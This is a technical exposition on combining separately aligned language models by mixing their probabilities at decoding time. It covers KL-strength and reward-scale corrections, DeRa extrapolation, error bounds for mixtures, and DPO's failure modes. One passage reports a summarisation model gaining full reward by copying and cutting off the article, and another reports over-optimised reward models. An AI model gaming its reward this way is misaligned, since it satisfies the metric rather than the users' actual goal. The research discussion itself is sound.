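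An exponent above one also calls for care. At 1.5, the mixture pushes harmlessness one and a half times as far as training did. The developer may have chosen β = 0.5 because smaller values produced worse text, and nothing in the algebra prevents the mixture from having the same problem.

To avoid negative exponents at every weighting, β must be at least as large as the largest β_i, here 0.5. This weakens the helpfulness model's effect. Even when it gets all the weight, its exponent is only 0.2, and the reference model's is 0.8. Someone training models to mix can avoid this trade-off by training all of them at or below the smallest β that users are likely to want, as long as training at that value still produces a usable model.

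If the references differ as well, the same exponents go on the ratios π_i/ρ_i in the formula with a chosen reference ρ_0.

### Rewards without a common scale

The correction assumes that a unit of one reward is worth as much to the user as a unit of another, which nothing in the models guarantees. An exact optimum depends on r_i and β_i only through the ratio r_i/β_i, so we can recover that ratio from the model and its reference, but not r_i or β_i separately.

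*IncentRL* (2026) likewise notes that β = 1 has no universal meaning as a balanced setting for agents whose penalty measures how far outcomes are from a preferred distribution. Without a penalty, even less is recoverable, because the reward's scale has no effect on behavior. As *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) puts it, an agent should not care whether its reward is in dollars or cents. A KL penalty makes the scale matter, but only relative to β.

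For mixing, a reward on the wrong scale has exactly the same effect as a different β. Suppose the harmlessness model was trained with β = 0.5 and the other model with β = 0.1, but the harmlessness reward model's scores are five times as spread out as the user thinks they should be. Dividing both the scores and β by five describes the same harmlessness model, now with β = 0.1. The two models then match on the user's scale, so the plain mixture with equal weights is already correct. Adjusting its exponents for the nominal β values would give harmlessness five times the weight of the other objective.

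Reward models for different objectives often have no common unit. For example, in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) score helpfulness with a model fitted to human comparisons and humour with the raw output of a classifier for humorous text. Shi and colleagues' dialogue experiment also used separate off-the-shelf reward models for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, so a shared β alone would not have made their equal weights represent equal importance.

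Another method, MO-ODPO, samples two responses and trains the model to prefer the one with the higher weighted reward. Lee and colleagues point out that unless the rewards share a scale, the reward that varies most determines which response is preferred. MO-ODPO therefore rescales each reward to roughly the range from 0 to 1, which requires knowing the reward's bounds.

In principle, rewards have a unit for DPO components and for PPO components whose reward models are trained on human choices. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward difference of 1 means that people choose the better response with odds of e to 1, or about 73% of the time. But this unit measures how much people agree, which is a poor guide to how much an objective matters. If 95% of people agree on which of two responses is less harmful and 65% agree on which is more helpful, the reward differences are about 2.9 and 0.6. Equal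 weights would then favor harmlessness, even if the user cares more about helpfulness.

A workable alternative is to measure each reward in units of its own standard deviation across the reference's responses to a prompt. This requires neither β_i nor the reward model, because for an exact optimum the standard deviation of the log-ratio over those responses, d_i, is the reward's standard deviation divided by β_i. The exponent becomes a_i = w_i/(β · d_i), where β now refers to the standardised rewards. The choice of prompts matters a great deal, because nearly every response to an everyday question is harmless, so the harmlessness reward barely varies and dividing by its small standard deviation would magnify trivial differences.

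Replacing reward scores with ranks also puts them on a common scale, but a decoder cannot do this after the models are trained. Exponents can stretch or shrink a reward, but converting to ranks also changes the relative sizes of the gaps between responses, which requires new training.

### Testing the rescaling on a single model

The factor β_i/β can be tested with one component and its reference, ρ. If training at β gives π_1, then under the rule, training at β/λ should give ρ^(1−λ) · π_1^λ. In decoding-time realignment (DeRa), Liu, Guo and colleagues mix the logits of π_1 and ρ with weights λ and 1 − λ and sample from the result. This gives the reference at λ = 0 and the trained model at λ = 1, and above 1 it extrapolates to a weaker KL penalty than the model had in training. The prediction can be tested by training another model at β/λ and comparing it with the mixture.

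Liu, Guo and colleagues began with a reward they could write down exactly. They fine-tuned the language model T5-small to summarise news articles, then trained it using PPO with β = 0.1. The reward was 0 for summaries with lengths between 40 and 50 and −1 for all others. As λ rose, the average reward rose similarly for realigned and retrained models, and their summaries had similar length distributions. The summaries got worse in both cases, since a model can earn full reward by copying the article and cutting it off at the right point.

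The more demanding test used summaries of Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. The policy was the larger T5-Large, the reward model was a second T5-Large, and training used a plain policy-gradient method, again with β = 0.1. The values of λ were 0.5, 2/3, 1, 2, 5 and 10, which correspond to KL strengths from 0.2 down to 0.01. For 1,000 test posts, another language model, PaLM 2, picked the better of two summaries shown in random order. The realigned and retrained models had similar win rates, even above λ = 1. The DeRa results also indicated that the original penalty was too strong, and the retrained models' results confirmed this. In a repeat with DPO, the two sets of win rates were correlated, and the DeRa results instead indicated that the penalty should be stronger.

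A win rate is a coarse measure, though, because two models can win equally often while assigning quite different probabilities. Liu, Guo and colleagues also checked how often each model gave the human-preferred summary a higher average log-probability per token than the rejected one. The realigned and retrained models scored similarly at small λ, but their scores diverged as λ increased beyond 1. This result is more worrying for mixing because a mixture uses the models' probabilities directly.

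The text can also degrade at high λ. A refusal generated at λ = 10 with Zephyr-7B, an open chat model trained with DPO, as the aligned model contained fused and misspelled words. The demonstration stored both models at 4-bit precision, and extrapolation may have magnified the rounding errors. In another demonstration, PaLM 2 had to rewrite lists of arguments as prose without adding anything. It invented less at λ = 2 than at low values, but at λ = 5 it copied the arguments word for word and inserted stray characters.

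These numbers give some idea of how a corrected mixture would behave. With exponents of 0.3, 1.5 and −0.8, the trained models have a total exponent of 1.8, as in DeRa at λ = 1.8. This is close to λ = 2, which worked in both the summarization and rewriting tasks. A target of β = 0.1 in the same example corresponds to λ = 3, where there is less reason to expect good results. The comparison is loose because two components trained on different rewards can disagree in ways that a single model cannot.

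### Later tests

The clearest evidence that interpolating is safer than extrapolating comes from image generation. In *DeRaDiff*, Manujith, Teoh and colleagues (2026) adapted the rule to diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise in many small steps. They aligned one such model, SDXL, separately at six KL strengths from 500 to 10,000. These strengths are on a different scale from those of language models. They then used individual models to imitate the others on 500 prompts. The table shows how well the model trained at 2,000 imitated the other five, judged by PickScore, a learned measure of which images people prefer.

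| Target β | λ | Retrained model | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4 | 0.2273 | 0.2243 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.2314 | 0.2296 |
| 5,000 | 0.4 | 0.2311 | 0.2312 |
| 8,000 | 0.25 | 0.2312 | 0.2309 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 0.2308 | 0.2305 |

Manujith and colleagues report the errors as percentages of the score, and the largest is 1.3%. These percentages make the method look more accurate than it is, because the retrained models' scores span just 0.0041. The error of 0.0003 when interpolating is small relative to that range, but the errors of 0.0018 at λ = 2 and 0.0030 at λ = 4 are not. The rule also worked well when the starting model had clearly over-optimised its reward. Interpolating from the model trained at 500 recovered much of the style and detail of the images from the model trained at 2,000. This supports training components at a low β and weakening them later.

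*Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) applied DeRa at λ = 2 to four language models trained with DPO. The table gives win rates in percent on two benchmarks of open-ended requests, where another model judges the responses. The AlpacaEval 2 win rates are corrected for response length.

| Base model | AlpacaEval 2, DPO | AlpacaEval 2, λ = 2 | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, λ = 2 |
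|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.2 | 36.5 | 45.5 | 58.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.2 | 28.6 | 26.2 | 36.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.4 | 4.5 | 11.6 | 19.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 8.4 | 4.5 | 15.6 | 9.9 |

Extrapolation helped both larger models on both benchmarks and mostly hurt the smaller ones. The smaller models' results call for some caution because their AlpacaEval scores at λ = 2 are identical, both with and without the length correction. This looks like a copying error in at least one row.

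Zhu and colleagues also found a way to avoid running two models. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model for 200 steps to imitate the mixed logits of itself and a version that reinforcement learning had made better and more concise. As λ rose from 0.5 to 10, its answers to problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, shrank steadily from about 10,700 tokens to 6,000. Accuracy peaked at 41% at λ = 1.5 and fell to 30% at λ = 10, no better than before the training. Brevity, the trait that the log-ratio carried most strongly, kept increasing as accuracy fell. The same approach could turn a corrected mixture into a single model, but only for one setting of the weights.

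### When the nominal β is misleading

Zhu and colleagues' results allow another test, which they do not discuss. Elsewhere in the paper, they vary the DPO settings for Qwen 2.5 7B. The model in the table above has the same scores as the one trained with β = 0.01 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. They also trained a model with β = 0.005 at the same learning rate, which is the model that DeRa at λ = 2 should imitate.

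Halving β in training had much less effect than doubling λ. Halving β raised the AlpacaEval score from 25.2% to 26.9% and the Arena-Hard score from 45.5% to 46.7%, while doubling λ raised them to 36.5% and 58.0%. This is likely because neither trained model had reached its optimum, so the length and speed of training determined the size of the log-ratios more than β did. The learning rate also mattered more than β. Increasing it tenfold, with β fixed at 0.01, cut the AlpacaEval score to 12.1%.

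If that explanation is right, putting nominal values of β into the formula for a_i can do more harm than good. Zephyr's developers trained with DPO on UltraFeedback at β = 0.1, and Zhu and colleagues used the same method and dataset at β = 0.01. If these values are taken at face value, equal weights on two such models would act as weights of 9% and 91%. But if halving β barely changes a model, a tenfold difference in β between two training runs is unlikely to make their log-ratios differ tenfold. The formula needs the effective KL strength, which has to be estimated from samples.

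Even with perfect optimisation, the same β can mean different things when one model serves several objectives. Lee and colleagues prove a result about this for MAESTRO, their alternative to mixing, which trains one model with PPO and writes the user's weights into the prompt, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". During training, an adversary shifts the distribution of weights towards those the model currently serves worst.

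The proposition compares two policies. A baseline trains on objective m alone with coefficient β_b. A single policy trains on M objectives with coefficient β_ours, while the weights w vary according to a distribution whose mean is μ. Suppose that this policy ignores the weights in its prompt. The objective is linear in the weights, so only their mean matters, and the optimum is

π(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) · exp(Σ_m μ_m · r_m(x, y)/β_ours)

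The coefficient on r_m in its log-ratio is μ_m/β_ours, while the baseline's is 1/β_b. For any objective with μ_m above zero, the two are equal if and only if

β_ours = β_b · μ_m

If the distribution is symmetric across objectives, μ_m is 1/M and the matching coefficient is β_b/M. With two objectives, a shared policy trained with a coefficient of 0.2 responds to each reward only as strongly as a single-objective model trained at 0.4. To match a single-objective model trained at 0.2, the shared policy needs a coefficient of 0.1.

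Lee and colleagues note that the result is exact only for a policy that ignores the stated weights, whereas MAESTRO is meant to follow them. For a policy that follows them, the formula leaves out a covariance between each weight and the effect of training on that objective. They therefore treat the scaling as a compromise that corrects for incomplete conditioning. The coefficient that matches a policy trained separately at weights w would be β_b · μ_m/w_m, which differs between objectives and changes as the adversary updates μ during training.

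Their experiments reduced the KL coefficient to a half and a third of the default 0.2 (0.1 and 0.067), and the trade-offs improved. But these runs also multiplied the target KL by the number of objectives. An automatic controller adjusts the penalty to keep the divergence near this target, so some of the gain may have come from letting the model move further from its reference.

Each component in a typical mixture has one objective, so the proposition does not apply to it directly. The proposition matters when someone compares a mixture with a single multi-objective model at the same nominal β, or uses a general chat model trained on a blend of rewards as a component. The log-ratio of a model trained on several rewards contains each reward at only a fraction of its full strength, and a single exponent scales them all together. A model trained without a KL term has no nominal β to correct.

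## How an error in one component reaches the mixture

The corrections for different references and KL strengths assume that every component is the exact optimum of its own training objective. Real training only gets near that optimum. To follow what happens to the shortfall, let p_i be the exact optimum for component i, and let π_i now stand for the model that training actually produced. The training error is the difference between their log-probabilities:

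e_i(x, y) = log π_i(y|x) − log p_i(y|x)

If e_i is 0.1 for some response, the trained model gives that response about 10% more probability than it should. The trained model's probabilities and the correct ones each sum to one, so a model that gives too much to some responses must give too little to others.

### The mixture's error and what it costs

Substituting π_i = p_i · exp(e_i) into a mixture with exponents a_i separates the exact part from the errors:

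π_mix(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x)^(1 − Σ_i a_i) · Π_i π_i(y|x)^(a_i)
 ∝ π*(y|x) · exp(Σ_i a_i · e_i(x, y))

Here π* is the optimum of the target objective, and the sum in the last line is the mixture's error, e_mix. The formula covers both the plain mixture, where the exponents are the user weights, and mixtures with corrected exponents. The reference model adds no error if the user has the right checkpoint, because the formula uses that model itself rather than an ideal that training has to approximate.

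The derivation of the exact optimum also gives the cost of missing it. For each prompt, the target objective of any policy π equals β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term is the best achievable value, so the mixture's loss is

loss = β · KL(π_mix ‖ π*)

An error of e_mix in the log-probabilities therefore does the same damage as an error of β · e_mix in the reward.

In the two-response example that introduced the product rule, the exact components gave response A probabilities of 0.73 and 0.12, and their equal mixture gave it 0.38. Suppose training of the first component stops halfway, so that its log-odds for A are 0.5 instead of 1. Its probability for A is then 0.62, and the mixture's is 0.32. The KL divergence from this mixture to the optimum is only 0.007 nats.

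### The published bound

Shi and colleagues prove a bound on this loss, which they call Theorem 4, for plain mixtures whose components share a reference and a KL strength. It has two conditions, which must hold for every prompt and every component:

- The trained model's log-probability is within L of the optimum's for every possible response.
- The divergences KL(ρ ‖ π_i) and KL(ρ ‖ p_i) are both at most C.

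The mixture's value V then falls short of the best possible value V* by a limited amount:

V* − V ≤ 2 · exp(C) · L

The proof measures value in units of β, so V* − V equals the KL divergence. In reward units, the bound is 2 · β · exp(C) · L. In their NeurIPS slides, Shi and colleagues say they studied this question only for the KL penalty, so mixtures of models trained with other divergences have no such guarantee.

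The factor exp(C) can be very large. Shi and colleagues argue that C is a small constant, because training restricts the divergence from the reference and developers usually stop early. But training penalises KL(π_i ‖ ρ), an average over the trained model's responses, while the theorem depends on KL(ρ ‖ π_i), an average over the reference's. The two can differ greatly. Suppose the reference gives a harmful and a harmless response equal probability, and safety training, as intended, cuts the harmful one to one in a million. The divergence that training penalises is then only 0.69 nats, but the one in the theorem is 6.2 nats, which makes exp(C) about 500.

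A user who runs the reference model alone, without mixing, incurs a loss of KL(ρ ‖ π*). Expanding π* as a product shows that this loss is at most the weighted average of the divergences KL(ρ ‖ p_i), and so at most C. The theorem improves on that guarantee only if 2 · exp(C) · L is less than C. L must therefore be below 0.18 nats even in the most favorable case, C = 1, and below 0.0062 nats in the safety example.

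### A gap in the proof

One step of the proof is invalid as written, though the theorem is true. Shi and colleagues need to bound the average of Σ_i w_i · log(p_i/π_i) over responses from π*, which is the mixture's error with its sign reversed. The probability of each response under π* is the product Π_i p_i^(w_i) divided by a constant. They replace this product with the weighted arithmetic mean Σ_i w_i · p_i, which is never smaller, by the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means (AM–GM).

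This step is invalid because the proof multiplies both sides of an inequality by the reversed error, which is negative for some responses, and multiplying by a negative number reverses the inequality. The step can fail with only three responses. Let the exact components have probabilities (0.49, 0.01, 0.50) and (0.01, 0.49, 0.50), with equal weights. Suppose both trained models give the first two responses 1.2 times the correct probability and the third 0.8 times. The proof requires the sum that uses the products to be no larger than the sum that uses the averages, but the former is 0.086 and the latter is 0.020. The proof repeats this step for responses from the mixture.

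The repair is easy because the first sum, divided by its constant, is an average of numbers that are all at most L, so it cannot exceed L. AM–GM and the factor exp(C) are therefore unnecessary.

### A direct argument and a tighter bound

Applying the same idea to the whole problem gives a shorter proof. What follows is an elementary derivation for non-negative weights that sum to one. Each e_i lies between −L and L, so their weighted average e_mix does too. Write the mixture as

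π_mix(y|x) = π*(y|x) · exp(e_mix(x, y)) / N(x)

where N(x) is the average of exp(e_mix) over responses from π*. Taking the logarithm of π_mix/π* and averaging over responses from the mixture gives

KL(π_mix ‖ π*) = E_mix[e_mix] − log N(x)

The first term is at most L. Since N(x) is at least exp(−L), the second term is also at most L, so the divergence is at most 2L. Because exp(C) is never below one, this proves the theorem's conclusion without its second condition.

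For small errors, a still better bound comes from introducing the errors gradually. Let π_t be proportional to π* · exp(t · e_mix), so that π_0 is the optimum and π_1 is the mixture. Let Λ(t) be the logarithm of the normalising constant of π_t. Its first derivative is the mean of e_mix under π_t, and its second derivative is the variance, Var_t(e_mix). The derivative of t · Λ′(t) − Λ(t) is therefore t · Var_t(e_mix). This expression is zero at t = 0 and equals the KL divergence at t = 1, so

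KL(π_mix ‖ π*) = ∫ t · Var_t(e_mix) dt, with t running from 0 to 1

In *Guerra Interpolation and Optimal Transport*, a paper about the physics of magnetic systems, Agliari, Barra and colleagues (2026) prove this identity for any finite set of outcomes. They checked the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. Responses up to a maximum length form a finite set, so the identity applies here.

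A quantity that always lies between −L and L has a variance of at most L². Replacing the variance with L² and integrating gives a bound of L²/2.

This is smaller than 2L whenever L is below 4. The best bound of this type comes from research on differential privacy, which limits how much an algorithm's output can reveal about any one person's data. Harrison and Manurangsi (2025), in *Exact zCDP Characterizations for Fundamental Differentially Private Mechanisms*, consider two distributions whose log-ratio varies over a range of width η. They prove that the KL divergence is at most

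η/(e^η − 1) + log((e^η − 1)/η) − 1

and that some pair of distributions reaches this value. For the mixture, η is 2L. When η is small the expression is close to η²/8, a bound they credit to earlier work, and this again equals L²/2. The table compares the bounds, in nats.

| L | Theorem 4 with C = 1 | 2L | L²/2 | Harrison and Manurangsi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.123 |
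| 1 | 5.4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 10.9 | 4 | 2 | 1.67 |
| 5 | 27 | 10 | 12.5 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 54 | 20 | 50 | 16.0 |

In the half-trained component example, L is 0.34. Theorem 4 bounds the loss at 1.05 nats, the direct argument gives 0.68, and L²/2 gives 0.058. The true loss was 0.007.

When errors are small, the loss in nats is about half the variance of e_mix over responses sampled from the optimum. Making the errors ten times smaller therefore makes the loss about a hundred times smaller. An error on a response that the optimum almost never gives adds almost nothing to the loss, unless the error is large enough to make that response common.

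Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025) use a similar effect in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*. They study a learner that repeatedly chooses actions and refines its estimate of the reward. With a KL penalty and deliberately optimistic estimates, they can bound the loss in terms of the square of the learner's uncertainty about the reward. The total loss over T rounds then grows only with log T, whereas an earlier analysis allowed growth with √T.

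The second-order result applies to sampling from the mixture, while MOD searches for the single response with the highest score. In that search, a tiny error can switch the choice between two nearly tied responses. If the search picks the mixture's most probable response, its log-probability under π* is within 2L of the best available, because the error can raise the chosen response's score by at most L and lower the best one's by at most L. This worst-case gap shrinks only in proportion to L.

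### Calibration

Shi and colleagues use Theorem 4 to bound a second quantity, the expected calibration error (ECE). They define it as the average gap between the probability that a policy gives a response and the response's true probability, taken over the policy's own responses. Their result is

ECE(π_mix) ≤ ECE(π*) + 4 · √(exp(C) · L)

It follows from the general inequality that the ECEs of two policies differ by at most 2 · √(2 · KL). Using L²/2 for the divergence instead improves the last term to 2L.

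Two probabilities can differ by at most one, so the original bound gives no information once exp(C) · L reaches 1/16, and the improved one gives none once L reaches 0.5. Even a good bound on this gap would be of little use for long text, because a prompt then has a vast number of possible responses, each with a minute probability. The gaps are minute too, so almost any policy looks well calibrated. The measure is more informative for short answers, such as a choice between a few options.

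### Why worst-case bounds fail for long responses

A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so its error is the sum of the token errors. L is the largest such sum over every possible response, including ones that no model would write. It grows with the maximum response length, and nobody can measure it, because the worst response may never appear in a sample.

The actual loss depends on the text that the mixture writes. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026), a paper on imitation learning, shows this in a lemma that covers any decision process with a KL penalty. A policy's loss equals the KL strength times the expected sum, over all steps, of the KL divergence between the policy's next-action distribution and the optimal policy's. In text generation, each action is a token, and the expectation is over text that the policy itself generates, so small errors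 at each token add up to a loss roughly proportional to the text's length.

Suppose a single trained model writes 200-token responses, with independent random errors at each token that have a standard deviation of 0.1. The variance of the total error is 200 × 0.01 = 2. The total is approximately normal because it is the sum of many independent errors, and for a normal distribution the variance stays the same as t goes from 0 to 1. The integral is then half the variance, or 1 nat. At β = 0.1, the loss is 0.1 units of reward.

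Now suppose that each of those errors is either +0.1 or −0.1. A response whose errors are all +0.1 has a total error of 20, so L is at least 20. Even if C is only 1, Theorem 4 then allows a loss of about 109 nats, and the direct argument allows 40. Both bounds are correct, but they are determined by a response that has less than a one in 10^60 chance of being drawn.

Developers may partly offset the effect of length by lowering β as length grows. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) notes that the gradient of a squared log-ratio penalty grows in proportion to the number of tokens. Keeping its strength constant therefore requires a β inversely proportional to length. If token errors stay the same size, this β also keeps the loss in reward units about constant, because the fall in β cancels the growth in KL divergence.

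The theory also does not predict how large the errors will be. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is mainly for the tabular setting, where a policy can assign each response a probability independently of the rest, and that it ignores the error from approximating a policy with a neural network. The inequality still holds for networks, since it applies to any π_i within L of its optimum, but the theory does not relate L to training. A network's parameters affect many responses at once, so an update that corrects one response can make another worse, and a low loss on the training data does not limit errors elsewhere.

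Mixing token by token is an approximation, which they list as a second limitation. It would remain even if every e_i were zero, so the loss it causes adds to the losses calculated here.

### When errors average out

Mixing can reduce training error. If two equally weighted components have errors like those in the 200-token example, and these errors are independent, the variance of their average is half that of either model, and the loss falls from 1 nat to 0.5. With three such components, it falls to 0.33.

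If the components make the same errors, averaging them leaves the loss at 1 nat. Two components trained from the same reference model, with the same algorithm and similar prompts, probably share some of their errors. With equal weights and a correlation of c between the two components' errors, the loss is (1 + c)/2 nats, or 0.75 when c is 0.5. How much the errors overlap depends on their causes, which differ between DPO and PPO.

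Some training error is systematic. The half-trained component's log-ratio was too small by the same factor for both responses, exactly as if its developer had doubled β. Mixing in other models doesn't average out this kind of error, but it is the easiest kind to correct, because doubling the component's exponent removes it entirely. A larger exponent only makes random errors larger.

### When exponents amplify errors

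For two components with errors of equal variance, the loss is proportional to a_1² + a_2² if the errors are independent and to (a_1 + a_2)² if they are identical. In the 200-token example, a single component loses 1 nat, so these expressions give the loss in nats as long as the errors remain approximately normal.

| Exponents | Independent errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
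| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.82 | 1 |
| 0.167, 0.833 | 0.72 | 1 |
| 0.3, 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 2, −1 | 5 | 1 |
| 4, −3 | 25 | 1 |
| 5, −4 | 41 | 1 |

The corrected exponents in the helpfulness and harmlessness example are 0.3 and 1.5, with a target β of 0.167. If the errors are independent, the correction raises the loss due to training error from 0.5 to 2.3 nats, so it is worth making only if the wrong weights were adding more than about 1.8 nats of loss.

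A larger target β reduces the loss from training error under the same correction. With β = 0.3, the exponents become 0.167 and 0.833, and the loss is 0.72 nats, or 0.22 in units of reward, down from 0.39. Doubling β halves every corrected exponent, which divides the loss in nats by four. Each nat then corresponds to twice as much reward, so the loss in reward halves. The drawback is that the mixture stays closer to its reference.

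Negative exponents are riskier. With exponents of 2 and −1, an error shared by both models mostly cancels, leaving the same loss as one model alone. Independent errors make the loss five times as large. If the models' errors are exactly opposite, subtracting the second model adds its error to the first's, and the loss is nine times as large. In the worst case, the mixture's error can reach L times the sum of the exponents' absolute values. For exponents of 4 and −3, that sum is 7, so the bound of L²/2 becomes 49 times as large.

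The closest available test is an experiment by Shi and colleagues that used negative weights. They started from Alpaca-7B, an instruction-tuned model, and used DPO to train one component to give better responses and another to give safer ones. They increased the weight on the first component from 1 to 5 while lowering the weight on the second from 0 to −4. A separate reward model scored the mixture's helpfulness at 7.28 for weights of (1, 0). The score rose to 8.68 at (4, −3) but fell to 7.49 at (5, −4), losing most of the gain.

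Amplified errors could have caused the drop, but an exact mixture could show the same pattern. Along this series of weights, theory guarantees only that the first reward minus the second does not fall on average. The first reward alone can fall if responses that score badly on the second also tend to score badly on the first. The evaluation also used an off-the-shelf reward model, which may not match what the component learned from its comparisons. The results give a single score for each setting, with no error bars.

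In the example that Shi and colleagues print, the mixture still wrote connected text at (5, −4), while averaging the two models' parameters with the same weights produced one word over and over. Both components came from the same reference model and the same family of preference data, so they may have shared errors that cancelled in the mixture. Training each component several times with different random seeds would help show whether independent errors caused the drop in helpfulness. If they did, the helpfulness scores should vary more from seed to seed as the weights become more extreme.

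## Where DPO models depart from the assumed optimum

The size of a component's training error, and how much of it the other components share, depend on how the developer trained the model. DPO never samples from the model during training, so it doesn't directly control the probabilities of responses outside the dataset.

### When DPO does reach the optimum

The DPO loss depends on the policy only through a margin m, the log-ratio of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. Suppose many people compare the same two responses, and a share p of them choose the first. The average loss for that pair is lowest at

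m = log(p/(1 − p))/β

Under the Bradley–Terry model, log(p/(1 − p)) is the difference between the two rewards, so the exact optimum has this same margin. Since probabilities sum to one, the margins between all the responses determine the whole policy. DPO's minimiser is therefore the exact optimum under these conditions:

- People's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model.
- The dataset has enough comparisons to estimate p accurately, and they link every response to every other, directly or through a chain.
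- The network can represent the policy that has all these margins.

Breaking the first condition harms the mixing theory least. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023) prove that DPO's minimiser is still a KL-regularised optimum for the reward that best fits people's choices under Bradley–Terry. The log-ratio is therefore still a reward divided by β, though that reward may poorly summarise what people want. For example, suppose three quarters of people prefer A to B, three quarters prefer B to C, and three quarters prefer C to A. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best fit gives all three the same reward, so DPO leaves the reference model unchanged.

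### When all the comparisons agree

That proof requires the best-fitting reward to be finite, and Azar and colleagues show how easily this requirement fails. Suppose 80% of people prefer A to B, and the reference model gives them equal probability. The best-fitting reward difference is then finite, at log 4, or 1.39. With β = 0.5, the correct log-probability margin is 2.8 and A's probability is 0.94. With β = 5, the margin is 0.28 and the probability is 0.57.

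Now suppose the dataset has only three comparisons of this pair. There is a 51% chance that all three favor A, which makes the observed share 1 and log(p/(1 − p)) infinite. The loss, −log σ(βm), then keeps falling as m grows, for any β. Preference datasets typically contain one comparison per pair, so the observed share is always 0 or 1. In this example, that single comparison would favor the wrong response 20% of the time.

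Azar and colleagues demonstrated the effect with three responses, A, B and C, comparing each pair once. A beat B and C, and B beat C. They trained a small softmax policy on these comparisons for 18,000 steps at several KL strengths. At every strength, DPO put nearly all the probability on A. A response that loses every comparison ends up with a probability near zero. They expect this to be common in real data, where most responses appear only once or twice.

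In practice, the length of training limits the margin. A simple model shows what this does to β. Treat the margin as a single number, starting at zero, that gradient descent adjusts to fit one comparison. In the limit of small steps it satisfies

βm + exp(βm) = 1 + β² · t

where t is the number of steps times the learning rate.

| Training time t | Margin with β = 0.1 | Margin with β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
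| 10 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 4.4 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 21.8 | 11.0 |
| 10,000 | 45.7 | 15.6 |
| Correct margin if 80% prefer A | 13.9 | 2.8 |

After a short run, the model with the larger β has moved further from its reference, although a larger β is meant to keep it closer. After a long run it is closer, but both margins are much too large. Real training differs from this simplified model because the same parameters have to fit many comparisons, some of which conflict. Developers also usually use the Adam optimiser, which rescales gradients and so removes most of β's influence on the first steps. Even so, the simplified model may explain why halving β changed so little in Zhu and colleagues' experiments.

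The following effects on a mixture are inferred from the algebra. Suppose the exact first component has log-odds of 2.8 for A, and the second has log-odds of −4. Their equal mixture should give A a probability of 0.35. If the first component has overfitted to a margin of 11, the mixture gives A a probability of 0.97, and the second component's stronger preference no longer determines which response the mixture favors. A smaller exponent corrects margins that are all too large by the same factor, but not margins that have the wrong sign because one annotator held a minority view.

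Overfitting probably does more harm by suppressing some responses than by favoring others. A log-ratio of −20 in one of two equally weighted components multiplies a response's score by e^(−10), about 1/22,000, and the other component is unlikely to offset this. Two components trained on the same labels would share these errors. If the objectives have separate labels for the same pairs, both components may still have oversized margins, but the annotators' chance choices will differ somewhat.

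Azar and colleagues' remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO), uses a squared loss that pulls each margin towards 1/(2β), so β keeps its effect. If everyone prefers A and the reference model gives both responses equal probability, IPO gives A a probability of σ(1/(2β)), which is 0.73 at β = 0.5 and 0.52 at β = 5. IPO's exact minimiser is also a KL-regularised optimum, but its reward is the probability of beating a random response from the policy that generated the data. IPO models can therefore serve as components, and their rewards all run from 0 to 1. Mixing an IPO model with a DPO model combines win rates with log-odds, so equal weights would not give the two objectives equal importance.

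### When the preferred response loses probability

*Beyond RLHF* (2025) points out that DPO has no explicit penalty for moving away from the reference. Its loss depends only on the relative probabilities of responses compared in the dataset. Suppose the reference gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, and the data compare only A and B. The policies (0.969, 0.010, 0.022) and (0.100, 0.001, 0.899) both make A 100 times as likely as B, so they have the same DPO loss. The first is the exact optimum if C's reward is midway between those of A and B. The second gives most of the probability to C, which does not appear in the data.

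Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, give a more extreme case, in which a policy with minimal DPO loss assigns probability 0.9 to a response that the reference model never produces. They also trained small networks on eight prompts with eight possible responses each, and DPO raised the probability of one response outside the preference data from 0.11 to 0.23.

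A fall in the preferred response's probability is an error only if the probability goes to responses with too little reward. The exact optimum lowers the probability of any response whose reward is below β · log Z(x), which may well include the better of two poor responses. If developers sample both responses in each pair from the reference, the average log-ratio over all of them is −KL(ρ ‖ π), which is never positive. The preferred responses therefore lose log-probability on average whenever that divergence is more than half the average margin.

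Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this fall "likelihood displacement" and show that it can be severe. In each run, they trained a model with DPO on a single prompt, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and one pair of one-word answers. The table gives the largest fall during training, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred answer | Answers that gained |
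|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Variants of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Variants of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | A variant of "No", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Variants of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |

This happens because a language model computes each token's logit as the product of the token's vector and the model's internal state. A DPO step moves the state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. "No" and "Never" have similar vectors, so the subtraction removes much of what they share, including their negative meaning. The remaining difference can point towards "Yes", in which case the step raises the logit of "Yes".

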